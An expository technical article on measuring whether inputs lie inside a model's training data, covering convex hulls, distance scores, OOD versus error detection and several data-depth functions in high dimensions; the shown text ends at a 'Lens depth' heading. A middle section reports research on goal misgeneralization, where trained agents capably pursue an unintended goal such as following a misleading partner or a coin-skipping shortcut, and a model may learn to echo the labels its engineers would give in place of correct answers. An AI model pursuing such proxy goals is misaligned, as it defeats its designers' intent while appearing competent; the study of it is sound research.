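# Measures of being inside the training data that stay informative in high dimensions

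## What it means for an input to be inside the training data

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function gives good outputs on a finite collection of examples, the training data. The trained model computes an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike the examples. People who rely on such models expect them to be reliable inside the training data and unreliable outside it, so they want to know where a new input lies relative to that data.

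The usual form of this expectation is that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. The philosopher David Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls it a folk theory, but a sound argument supports it. For any region of inputs, infinitely many functions agree inside the region and differ outside it, as Gorard, Hakim and Juno (2026) point out in *BEACONS*, a paper on solving the equations of physics with neural networks. Data from the region alone therefore cannot settle which function is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of the sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, the first five terms of its power series. The two never differ by more than 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

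ReLU networks, a common type whose units output either zero or their input, compute a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how training creates no new creases beyond the data, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely. For example, if a network has learned x² between −3 and 3, and its last piece has the correct height and slope at 3, it outputs 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Nothing in the output shows where the data ended.

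However, a network's predictions can be accurate even for inputs outside the training data. Gorard and colleagues prove limits on their networks' error far from the training region, for equations whose solutions have a smoothness that mathematicians can work out in advance. Knowing this smoothness makes it possible to limit the error without data from that region.

### The convex hull

The usual formal version of "inside" is the convex hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as the case where a new input falls in the hull of the training points or on its boundary, and extrapolation as every other case. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with non-negative weights that sum to one:

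$$\text{Hull} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of the training points is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around pins at those points. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points, with weights that sum to one and are never negative. If the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside because weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ produce it. The point (3, 3) is outside because the only weights that sum to one and produce it are −½, ¾ and ¾, and the first is negative.

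With more points and more coordinates the same check becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. To test a point $z$, a solver looks for weights that satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i x_i = z, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

There is nothing to minimise, so the objective can be a constant. If some set of weights meets all the conditions, $z$ is inside. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) use this test in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, but their printed program omits the condition that the weights be non-negative. Without it, every point in the plane would pass the test in the triangle example.

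Barbiero and colleagues also note that a point just outside the hull but close to known examples may be easier for a model than a point inside the hull where examples are sparse. They still expect points outside to be harder in most practical cases. A more serious weakness of the definition is that almost every new input falls outside the hull once the data have more than a few dozen dimensions.

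Whether an input counts as inside the training data also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Freeborn recounts an experiment by Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. The network worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, well inside the hull. In binary, however, every even number ends in 0, and a weighted average of zeros is always 0, so every odd number lies outside the hull.

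### Feature space and three kinds of dimension

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The space of such lists at an inner layer is called feature space, or latent space, and researchers often use the last layer before the output. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, that layer has 512 numbers per image, while an ImageNet photograph at the size Balestriero and colleagues use has 150,528. Any measure of position can use either the input space or feature space, and the results may differ.

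The word "dimension" can also mean different things. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates. The span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data locally.

A curve through the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, shows how intrinsic, span and ambient dimension can differ. Balestriero and colleagues use a curve of this sort. A simple version starts at the origin of a space with 100 coordinates and runs straight to the point that has a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, then to the point whose only 1 is in the second coordinate, and so on through all 100. The distance along the curve determines a position on it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. No flat subspace smaller than the whole space contains every corner, so the span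 dimension is 100. Appending 900 coordinates that are always zero raises the ambient dimension to 1,000 without changing the other two.

Whether a new point falls inside the hull depends on how many dimensions the curve spans, even though the curve itself is always one-dimensional. Each leg of the walk is an edge of the simplex, and a point on an edge is a weighted average only of points on the same edge. A new point is therefore inside the hull only if training points lie on both sides of it on its own leg. If 20 training points fall at random on a walk of three legs, with each leg equally likely, about 71% of new points are inside. On a walk of a hundred legs, fewer than 1% are.

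For this reason, some researchers prefer to define interpolation along the curved surface near which natural data are thought to lie. Freeborn attributes this proposal to François Chollet and thinks that most predictions of a deep network are probably both outside the hull and close to the surface.

### Two distances

Distances replace the hull's yes or no with a number. The simpler of the two in widest use is the k-nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from an input to its k-th closest training point:

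$$d_k(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features (or the raw input itself) and $x_{(k)}$ is the k-th closest training point. With k = 1, a single stray example can make an odd input look familiar, and a larger k guards against that. In the triangle example, the point (−0.1, −0.1) is outside the hull and 0.14 from its nearest training point, while the centre of the triangle is inside the hull and 1.89 from its nearest training point. The two measures therefore rank these points in opposite orders, which is the case Barbiero and colleagues had in mind.

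Mahalanobis distance compares the input with a summary of the data, the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the data spread in each direction:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations. Suppose the data have mean zero and two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. Classifier applications commonly compute one mean per class and use the distance to the nearest one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines this version.

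A summary of the training data can mislead about whether an input is close to any example. If the training points form an even ring, the centre of the ring has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, but its nearest-neighbour distance is the ring's full radius.

### Three different questions

Discussions of whether an input is "in distribution" often run together three questions:

- Did the input come from the training distribution, the source that produced the training data?
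- Is it near the training points?
- Will the model be wrong on it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to determine whether an input came from the same source as the training data, and many methods do this by measuring how near the input is to the training data in feature space. Li and colleagues argue that substituting nearness for origin causes errors that no refinement of the distance can remove. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it was bound to mislabel because it had no dog class. Telling cats from trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs landed among the cats in feature space. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with a score of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

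Whether an input comes from the same source as the training data is also a separate question from whether the classifier gets it wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, distinguish an "outlier label", which marks inputs from a changed source, from a "failure label", which marks inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In their example, a classifier for apes and bears may well correctly name an ape from a breed absent in training, even though the photograph is in some sense an outlier. It may also misread an ordinary bear, and a detector scored on the outlier label gains credit for letting that bear through. Jaeger and colleagues object that the stated purpose of most of this literature is to detect errors, but its evaluations test something else.

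### What a useful measure has to do

A measure that gives nearly all new inputs the same result cannot be used to distinguish the risky ones from the rest.

The measure must also be possible to estimate from a finite sample. The nearest-neighbour distance needs only the stored training points, although a sparse sample will leave gaps. Mahalanobis distance with 512 features requires a covariance matrix with 131,328 separate entries, and with too few training points that matrix has no inverse, so the distance cannot be computed.

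The measure must also give higher values to inputs the model gets wrong. The standard metric for this ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that the measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a model gets three inputs right, with nearest-neighbour distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two inputs wrong, with distances of 0.4 and 0.9. Matching each error with each correct answer gives six pairs. The error at 0.9 ranks above all three correct answers, and the error at 0.4 ranks above two of them. The error ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC, with errors as the positive class, is 0.83. A hull test that puts all five inputs outside the hull would tie every pair and score 0.5, the same as chance.

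The inputs at 0.6 and 0.9 have the largest distances. If they were the only ones from a different source, the AUROC for detecting origin would be 1, even though the same distances detect error only fairly well.

Real classifiers show a much wider gap. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on the same images by different methods. The k-nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.879 for separating ImageNet pictures from those of other datasets, but 0.632 for separating misclassified ImageNet pictures from correctly classified ones. GRAM, a score built from statistics of the features at several layers, reached about 0.90 on the first task and 0.500 on the second. The classifier's confidence in its top answer, which does not measure position, reached 0.848 on the second task. A high AUROC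 in this field is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the score was tested on separating inputs by origin or by classification error.

Jaeger and colleagues observe that AUROC can also be misleading. A detection method that alters the classifier can make it less accurate and still raise AUROC, because the added errors are easy to detect. They prefer the error rate among the inputs that remain after filtering, averaged over all cut-offs, because extra errors make it worse.

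### Incompetence and wrong goals

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes that robustness has two axes, one for capabilities and one for the objective. In a new situation, a system may break, or it may competently pursue something its designers did not want. Mikulik considers the second outcome more dangerous in general.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both outcomes. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. During training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, collected penalty after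 penalty, and did worse than if it had done nothing.

Following the wrong partner is a case of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses this term for an agent that still acts capably in a new environment but gets low reward and appears to optimise a different reward. In its best-known example, an agent in the video game CoinRun runs past the coin to the end of the level. This can happen even when the reward is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about question answering. Even if every training label is correct, a model may learn to give either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and the two labels are the same throughout training if the engineer was never mistaken there.

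The misleading partner is the harder case for any measure that uses only inputs. An upside-down view is unusual as a whole, so a distance measure has a fair chance of detecting it. With the misleading partner, the terrain and spheres are of a familiar kind, and the signs of trouble are the partner's route and the penalties.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" therefore earn nearly the same reward in training. Moving the cheese a few squares in a familiar maze barely changes the input, but the two goals now require different paths. A maze with walls unlike any in training may be far from the data, but if the cheese is still in its corner, both goals lead to the same path.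 If the rival goal were "go to the yellow object", moving the cheese would be harmless but recolouring it would not. Which changes are dangerous depends on the pair of goals, and the input alone does not determine that pair.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal performs badly on the true goal. They prove that if such mazes make up a small enough share of training, a policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal. If rewards are scaled between 0 and 1 and one maze in 200 is distinguishing, that policy loses at most 0.005 in reward on average. An agent can therefore pursue the wrong goal even in a maze that was in its training data.

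How a network acts on an input also depends partly on chance. Shah and colleagues note that when two settings of a network's parameters both fit the training data, the random starting values may determine which one training finds. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore act differently on the same input, one as intended and one not. The distance between two raw inputs is the same for both networks, but their distance in feature space can differ because each network computes its own features.

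## Why convex hulls and half-space depth stop working as dimension grows

A new input lies inside the hull only if the training points surround it, and the number of points needed for that grows very fast with the dimension. Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem for $n$ training points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, which they attribute to *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988). In their version, a new point from the ball is almost certain to be inside the hull if $n$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost certain to be outside if $n$ is below that.

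However, *Half-space depth of log-concave probability measures* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022) puts the threshold for the same ball near $d^{d/2}$. In 30 dimensions this is about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$, while the earlier threshold is about 1,100, so the two cannot both be correct for the same event.

### How many points a hull needs

A short argument rules out the smaller number. A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, the flat boundary that cuts a space in two. If a new point $x$ lies in the hull, every half-space that contains $x$ must also contain a training point. Otherwise all the training points, and every weighted average of them, including $x$, would lie on the other side.

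If $x$ lies in the convex hull of $n$ training points inside a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred at the origin, then the half-space that begins at $x$ and faces directly away from the centre contains some training point $x_i$, so $x_i \cdot x \ge \lVert x \rVert^2$. This means $x$ lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to $x_i$. The smaller ball has radius at most ½, so it takes up at most $2^{-d}$ of the large ball's volume. There are $n$ such balls, one for each training point, so the hull fills at most $n/2^d$ of the large ball.

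With 1,100 training points in 30 dimensions, at most about one new point in a million falls inside their convex hull. The theorem as Balestriero and colleagues state it is therefore wrong about new points, but correcting it strengthens their conclusion that new inputs almost always fall outside the hull.

The larger number follows from the size of a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a ball. A cut at distance $r$ from the centre leaves a cap that fits inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so its share of the volume is at most $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$. The true share is somewhat smaller, but the difference matters little next to the exponential. If a cap's share is well below $1/n$, it probably contains no training point. The hull therefore reaches out to roughly the radius at which

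$$(1-r^2)^{d/2} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Setting $n = d^{d/2}$ gives $1 - r^2 = 1/d$. A ball of that radius fills a fraction $r^d = (1-1/d)^{d/2}$ of the unit ball, which approaches $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%, as $d$ grows.

Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove the general version. If the number of points is $n = (d/2x)^{d/2}$ for a fixed $x > 0$, the expected share of the ball inside the hull approaches $e^{-x}$ as the dimension $d$ grows. The share rises abruptly from near 0 to near 1 only when $n$ is measured on a logarithmic scale. In 30 dimensions, their formula, which is exact only in the limit, gives a share of 1% at about $5 \times 10^7$ points and 99% at about $4 \times 10^{47}$.

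The smaller number appears to mark a different event, the first time that one of the training points falls inside the hull of the others. For this to happen, a training point must lie unusually close to the centre, and another must lie in the cap beyond it. About $n r^d$ training points lie within radius $r$, and the chance that the cap beyond such a point contains another is about $n(1-r^2)^{d/2}$. The product is

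$$n^2 \left[ r^2 (1-r^2) \right]^{d/2},$$

which is largest at $r^2 = ½$, where it equals $n^2/2^d$. It reaches 1 at $n = 2^{d/2}$. This matches the quoted threshold apart from the division by $d$, which is too fine a correction for such a rough argument.

Later in the same paper, Balestriero and colleagues discuss this event, which mathematicians call the convex position problem. Shared names may have added to the confusion, since Bonnet and colleagues credit the condition $n \ge d^{d/2}$ to a different paper by Bárány and Füredi, about approximating a ball with polytopes.

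The threshold differs for other shapes. For a solid cube it is about $2.14^d$ points, or roughly 8 billion in 30 dimensions, according to a result of Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid cited by Brazitikos and colleagues. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid also found that if the training points are random corners of the cube, about $1.21^d$ of them are enough for the hull to fill most of the cube's volume. But when every input is a string of zeros and ones, new inputs are corners too. A new corner is inside the hull only if it repeats a training point, because no corner is an average of other corners.

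### Why span dimension governs the collapse

A point is outside the hull if a hyperplane has the point on one side and all the training points on the other. Each extra dimension of the span gives such a hyperplane another direction in which to tilt. Tilting along a coordinate that never varies doesn't help separate the points, because they all have the same value there. The ambient dimension therefore has no effect of its own.

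A low intrinsic dimension does not remove any of these directions. A circle is an extreme case, with intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 2. A new point on it is never inside the convex hull of other points on the circle, however many there are, because a line close to the tangent at the new point separates it from the rest.

Balestriero and colleagues tested the role of each dimension in simulations with 500,000 random trials. When they placed Gaussian data in a flat four-dimensional subspace and enlarged the space around it, the chance of a new point falling inside the hull did not change. With the curve around a simplex, the chance fell as the curve spanned more dimensions. They found a similar decline with real images.

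They also conclude that the number of training points must grow exponentially with the span dimension, whatever the intrinsic dimension, but this is too strong for the straight-edged walk described in the previous section. Only the training points on a new point's own leg matter, and an average of 20 per leg puts it inside about 90% of the time, so a walk of 100 legs needs about 2,000 points. The span dimension determines how many directions are available for separating a point from the data, but the number of points needed also depends on the shape of the data.

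The span dimension also counts directions in which the data barely vary as fully as those in which they vary widely. Rescaling the data and a point together along any direction leaves the weights in a weighted average unchanged, so it cannot move the point into or out of the hull. Suppose a data set varies widely in 5 dimensions and has random noise a million times smaller in 95 others. For most purposes the data are five-dimensional, but a new point from the same distribution is no more likely to fall inside the hull than if the data varied equally in all 100 dimensions.

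### Half-space depth

Statisticians developed depth functions to rank points from the centre of a distribution outwards, and half-space depth is the best known of them. The half-space depth of a point $x$ is the smallest share of the distribution $P$ in any half-space that contains $x$:

$$\text{depth}(x) = \inf \{ P(H) : H \text{ is a closed half-space containing } x \}.$$

On a line, the half-space depth of $x$ is the smaller of the shares of the data on either side of it, and the median has the highest depth, ½. In more dimensions, a point deep in the data has plenty of data on every side, while a point near the edge has little data beyond it in at least one direction.

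In practice the distribution is unknown, so the sample depth uses the share of training points instead. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) has a sample depth of ⅓, because every half-plane that contains it also contains at least one corner, and some contain only one. The point (3, 3) has a sample depth of zero, because the half-plane where the coordinates sum to 6 or more contains it but no corners.

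If a point is outside the hull, some hyperplane separates it from all $n$ training points, so its sample depth is zero. If it is inside, every half-space containing it also contains a training point, so its sample depth is at least $1/n$. Sample depth can therefore distinguish between points inside the hull, but not between points outside it.

The depth under the true distribution, or population depth, also limits the chance of being in the hull. Choose the half-space that gives $x$ its depth. The point can be in the hull only if at least one of the $n$ training points lands in that half-space, so

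$$P(x \in \text{Hull}) \le n \cdot \text{depth}(x).$$

Brazitikos and colleagues use this inequality and a converse of it to derive results about convex hulls from results about half-space depth. The spherical caps above are an example, since the half-space that determines a point's depth in a ball cuts off the cap beyond that point.

Their main theorem concerns log-concave distributions, those whose density has a concave logarithm. This family includes every Gaussian and every uniform distribution on a convex shape. If $X$ is a random draw from such a distribution, its average depth satisfies

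$$e^{-c_1 d} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{depth}(X)] \;\le\; e^{-c_2 d / L^2},$$

where the upper bound requires $d$ to be large enough. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and do not depend on the distribution. $L$, the isotropic constant, compares the distribution's peak density with its spread, and is about 0.4 for a Gaussian in any dimension. When Brazitikos and colleagues wrote, the best known bound allowed $L$ to grow like $\sqrt{\ln d}$, which still guaranteed an average depth below $e^{-cd/\ln d}$ for every log-concave distribution, with $c$ another positive constant.

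The proof of the upper bound has two steps. First, a standard inequality shows that, for any direction $v$, the share of the distribution beyond $x$ in that direction is at most $e^{-(v \cdot x - \Lambda(v))}$, where $\Lambda(v) = \ln \mathbb{E}\, e^{v \cdot X}$. Minimizing over $v$ gives the bound $e^{-\Lambda^*(x)}$, where $\Lambda^*$ is the Cramér transform of the distribution. For the standard Gaussian, $\Lambda^*(x)$ is $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$. Second, Brazitikos and colleagues show that the region where $\Lambda^*$ is small has so little volume that few draws land there.

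The question behind the theorem came from research on correcting AI systems' errors. If the average depth is exponentially small, then even among exponentially many random points, a hyperplane can very probably separate each point from all the others. A simple linear rule could then pick out a single faulty case without affecting the rest, so the property that makes the hull useless for judging new inputs would help with correcting errors.

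### The Gaussian case

For a standard Gaussian the depth has an exact formula. The distribution looks the same from every direction, so the half-space with the smallest share is the one that faces directly away from the centre. As Nagy, Schütt and Werner (2018) note in *Data depth and floating body*, this gives

$$\text{depth}(x) = \Phi(-\lVert x \rVert),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

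A random draw's squared distance from the centre averages $d$, so a typical point lies about $\sqrt{d}$ away and has a depth near $\Phi(-\sqrt{d})$. The depth is 0.0008 in 10 dimensions, $2 \times 10^{-8}$ in 30, and about $10^{-113}$ in 512, the number of features in the last layer of ResNet-18. By the inequality above, a typical new point in 30 dimensions has at most a 2% chance of being in the hull of a million training points.

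Average depth overstates the depth of a typical point because rare points near the centre raise the average. In 30 dimensions, the average is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, roughly 140 times the typical depth.

The Gaussian formula gives a typical depth of 0.013 in 5 dimensions. Adding 95 dimensions of independent Gaussian noise lowers it to about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, however weak the noise is, because depth, like hull membership, does not change when a direction is rescaled.

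### Small depths and tied depths

Depth can be informative even when it is very small. Population depth ranks Gaussian points perfectly by distance from the centre in any finite dimension. In 512 dimensions, most draws lie within about 0.7 of the typical distance, 22.6, yet the depth at the near end of that range is nearly $10^{14}$ times the depth at the far end. Anyone who knew the distribution could use the logarithm of the depth as a score.

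That score would measure how central a point is, which can differ from how likely it is. Dutta, Ghosh and Chaudhuri (2011), in *Some intriguing properties of Tukey's half-space depth*, study densities that fall with the distance $(\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$ from the centre. They prove that points of equal density have equal depth only when $p = 2$, the ordinary Euclidean distance. If the density contours are squares, for example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, but (1, 1) has a lower depth because a diagonal line through it cuts off less of the distribution.

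A more serious problem is that sample depth gives almost every new point a value of zero. With fewer than about $2^{d/2}$ training points drawn from a ball, the training points tie as well. None is inside the hull of the others, so a hyperplane can separate each one from the rest, and each has a sample depth of exactly $1/n$. For 1,000 points in 30 dimensions, the chance that any of them has a greater depth is below 0.1%. Once the dimension exceeds the number of training points, the hull has no volume. Dutta and colleagues note that the sample depth is then zero for almost every point if the distribution has a density.

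Sample depth can be close to population depth at every point and still be useless for ranking new inputs. Nagy and colleagues report the well-known guarantee that, for any distribution, the largest difference between the two over all points shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This limits the size of the error but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a point's depth is $2 \times 10^{-8}$, an estimate of zero is off by only $2 \times 10^{-8}$, but new inputs that all receive an estimate of zero can't be ranked.

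### Simplicial and projection depth

Simplicial depth replaces half-spaces with simplices. A point's simplicial depth is the probability that it lies inside a simplex whose corners are $d+1$ random draws. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri (2014), in *On data depth in infinite dimensional spaces*, cite a result of Regina Liu that the maximum simplicial depth is only $2^{-d}$ for any distribution that has a density and is angularly symmetric, meaning that opposite directions from the centre are equally likely.

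The maximum simplicial depth of $2^{-d}$ follows from counting signs. Put the centre at the origin. Any $d+1$ vectors in general position in $d$ dimensions satisfy exactly one equation of the form $\sum_i c_i x_i = 0$, apart from rescaling, and the simplex with those vectors as corners contains the centre exactly when all the coefficients $c_i$ have the same sign. By symmetry, all $2^{d+1}$ sign patterns are equally likely, and two of them meet this condition, so the probability is $2^{-d}$. In 30 dimensions, even the most central point has a simplicial depth of less than one in a billion, whereas its half-space depth is still ½. Simplicial depth computed from the training data is also zero everywhere outside the convex hull, since the hull contains every simplex whose corners are training points.

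Projection depth uses the direction in which a point looks most unusual. For each direction $u$, it compares the point's position along $u$ with a typical value $\theta$ and a measure of spread $\sigma$:

$$PD(x) = \left[ 1 + \sup_u \frac{|u \cdot x - \theta(u \cdot X)|}{\sigma(u \cdot X)} \right]^{-1}$$

If $\theta$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the largest ratio is exactly the Mahalanobis distance $D(x)$, and projection depth is $1/(1+D(x))$. It falls much more slowly than the other two depths, as these values for a standard Gaussian show:

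| Dimension | Half-space depth, typical point | Simplicial depth, centre | Projection depth, typical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.15 |
| 512 | about 10⁻¹¹³ | about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 0.04 |

Projection depth therefore remains usable in hundreds of dimensions if the training set is large enough to estimate the covariance. If there are no more training points than dimensions, all the training points have the same position along some direction. Their spread in that direction is zero, so almost every new point gets a projection depth of zero.

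### Infinitely many dimensions

Statisticians who study curves, such as a year of temperatures, often treat each curve as a point with infinitely many coordinates. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri prove that half-space depth and projection depth both fail for many distributions of this kind. Their theorem covers random sequences $X_1, X_2, \dots$ whose expected squares have a finite sum. Let $Y_k$ be what remains of $X_k$ after the best linear prediction from the earlier coordinates, and let $\tau_k$ be its standard deviation. They make three assumptions:

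- Every $\tau_k$ is above zero, so each coordinate adds something new.
- The dependence between distant $Y_k$ fades fast enough. Formally, the sequence is α-mixing, and its mixing coefficients satisfy $\sum_k \alpha_k^{1-1/(2p)} < \infty$ for some $p \ge 1$.
- For some $r > p$, a single finite bound holds for all the moments $\mathbb{E}\,(Y_k/\tau_k)^{2r}$.

Under these assumptions, half-space depth is zero for almost every draw from the distribution, and so is projection depth computed with the mean and standard deviation. Gaussian sequences meet the assumptions as long as no coordinate is redundant. A second theorem gives the same result for Gaussian random functions on an interval when their covariance is positive definite.

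Dutta and colleagues had earlier proved the half-space result for independent coordinates with mean zero, variances $\sigma_i^2$ with a finite sum, and a condition on fourth moments. Their proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean. Applied to a well-chosen half-space in the first $m$ coordinates, it gives

$$\text{depth}(x) \le \left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{x_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} \right)^{-1}.$$

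For a random draw, each term of the sum averages 1, so the sum grows without limit as $m$ increases, and the depth must be zero. In $d$ dimensions, the same argument applies to any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix and limits the depth of a typical point to about $1/d$. This bound is far weaker than the exponential one for log-concave distributions.

The centre of a symmetric distribution has a population depth of ½ even in infinitely many dimensions. But Kuelbs and Zinn (2013) prove in *Concerns with functional depth* that, when the coordinates are independent and meet mild conditions, the centre's sample depth is zero with probability one for a sample of any size. With ten draws, the chance that all ten fall below the centre in a given symmetric coordinate is about 1 in 1,000. Among infinitely many independent coordinates, this is certain to happen in at least one, and a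 half-space along that coordinate then contains the centre but none of the draws.

Real networks have finitely many features, so these theorems describe a limit that their feature spaces only approach. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri attribute the failure partly to how many directions there are. Half-space depth and projection depth both depend on the single worst direction, and with infinitely many dimensions there is almost always a worse one. Spatial depth avoids this problem because it averages the directions from a point to the data.

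## Depth functions and distances that survive high dimension

Spatial depth, integrated rank-weighted depth and lens depth average over directions or over pairs of training points, whereas half-space depth depends only on the worst direction. Each of these averaged depths gives an ordinary new input a score well above zero in any number of dimensions.

### Spatial depth

To find the spatial depth of a point $x$, draw an arrow of length one from each training point towards $x$ and average the arrows. The depth is one minus the length of the average:

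$$SD(x) = 1 - \left\lVert \, \mathbb{E}\, \frac{x - X}{\lVert x - X \rVert} \, \right\rVert$$

Spatial depth is near 1 in the middle of the data, where the arrows come from all sides and cancel, and near 0 far from the data, where they all point nearly the same way. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) has a spatial depth of 0.96. The points (3, 3) and (30, 30) both have a half-space depth of zero, but their spatial depths are 0.37 and 0.002.

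With $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, the calculation takes about $nd$ operations. It doesn't search over directions or invert a matrix, so it also works when there are more dimensions than training points.

Spatial depth does not vanish for a high-dimensional Gaussian. A training point and a typical new point $x$ both lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, in almost perpendicular directions, so the unit arrow from the training point towards $x$ makes an angle of about 45° with the line from the centre to $x$. This holds for nearly every training point, and the sideways parts of the arrows cancel when averaged. The average arrow therefore has a length of about cos 45°, or 0.707, and the depth, which is one minus this length, is about 0.293 however large $d$ is.

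Dutta and Ghosh (2015) prove in *Multi-scale Classification using Localized Spatial Depth* that the depth of a new draw tends to this value, $1 - \sqrt{1/2}$, for many other distributions. They assume that averages across the coordinates converge as the number of coordinates grows, which happens when no small group of coordinates dominates and the coordinates are only weakly dependent.

The average arrow is also easy to estimate from a sample. *The Spatial Distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related Quantiles and Depths* (Chakraborty and Chaudhuri, 2014) shows that under mild conditions the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, even in infinitely many dimensions.

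Spatial depth stays the same if the data and the point move, rotate or change scale together, but it changes if a single coordinate is rescaled. It therefore lacks affine invariance. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (Mozharovskyi and Valla, 2022) lists this property among the usual requirements for a depth function. Standardizing the data with an estimated covariance matrix restores the invariance, but the matrix becomes difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

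The lack of invariance can be useful, because faint noise in many extra directions makes half-space depth collapse but hardly changes plain spatial depth. But an input can also break a tight pattern, such as two features that were almost equal throughout training, without losing much spatial depth.

### Integrated rank-weighted depth

Integrated rank-weighted depth projects the data onto a line in a random direction $u$, finds the half-space depth on that line, and averages over all directions:

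$$D_{IRW}(x) = \mathbb{E}_u \min\{F_u(u \cdot x),\; 1 - F_u(u \cdot x)\}$$

Here $F_u(t)$ is the share of the distribution whose projection onto $u$ is at most $t$. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, use this depth to detect unfamiliar text. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw $K$ random directions.
2. Project the training points and the new point onto each direction.
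3. For each direction, find the share of training points on either side of the new point and keep the smaller share.
4. Average the $K$ results.

The cost is about $Knd$ operations.

For a fresh draw from any continuous distribution, the average depth is exactly ¼ in any dimension. In any one direction, the new point's rank among the projections is uniform between 0 and 1. The smaller of that rank and one minus that rank averages ¼, and averaging over directions leaves this unchanged. Some definitions, including the one in *Differentially private multivariate medians* (2022), double the depth, which makes the average ½.

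The number of directions affects only the precision of the estimate. The one-dimensional depth of a typical point has a standard deviation of 0.144 across directions, so an average over 1,000 directions has a random error of about 0.005.

Random Tukey depth, which takes the minimum over the same random directions, works less well. With 1,000 directions, the expected minimum for a typical point is about 0.0005, but the smallest nonzero share possible with 1,000 training points is 0.001. The result also keeps falling as the number of directions grows, and Chakraborty and Chaudhuri note that there is no clear guidance on how many to use. They make the same complaint about averaged depths, which also require choosing a distribution of directions.

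Colombo and colleagues draw directions evenly, so their depth is not affine invariant. *A Pseudo-Metric between Probability Distributions based on Depth-Trimmed Regions* (2021) describes a version that adjusts each direction with an estimated covariance matrix, but this brings back the difficulty of estimating that matrix.

### Lens depth

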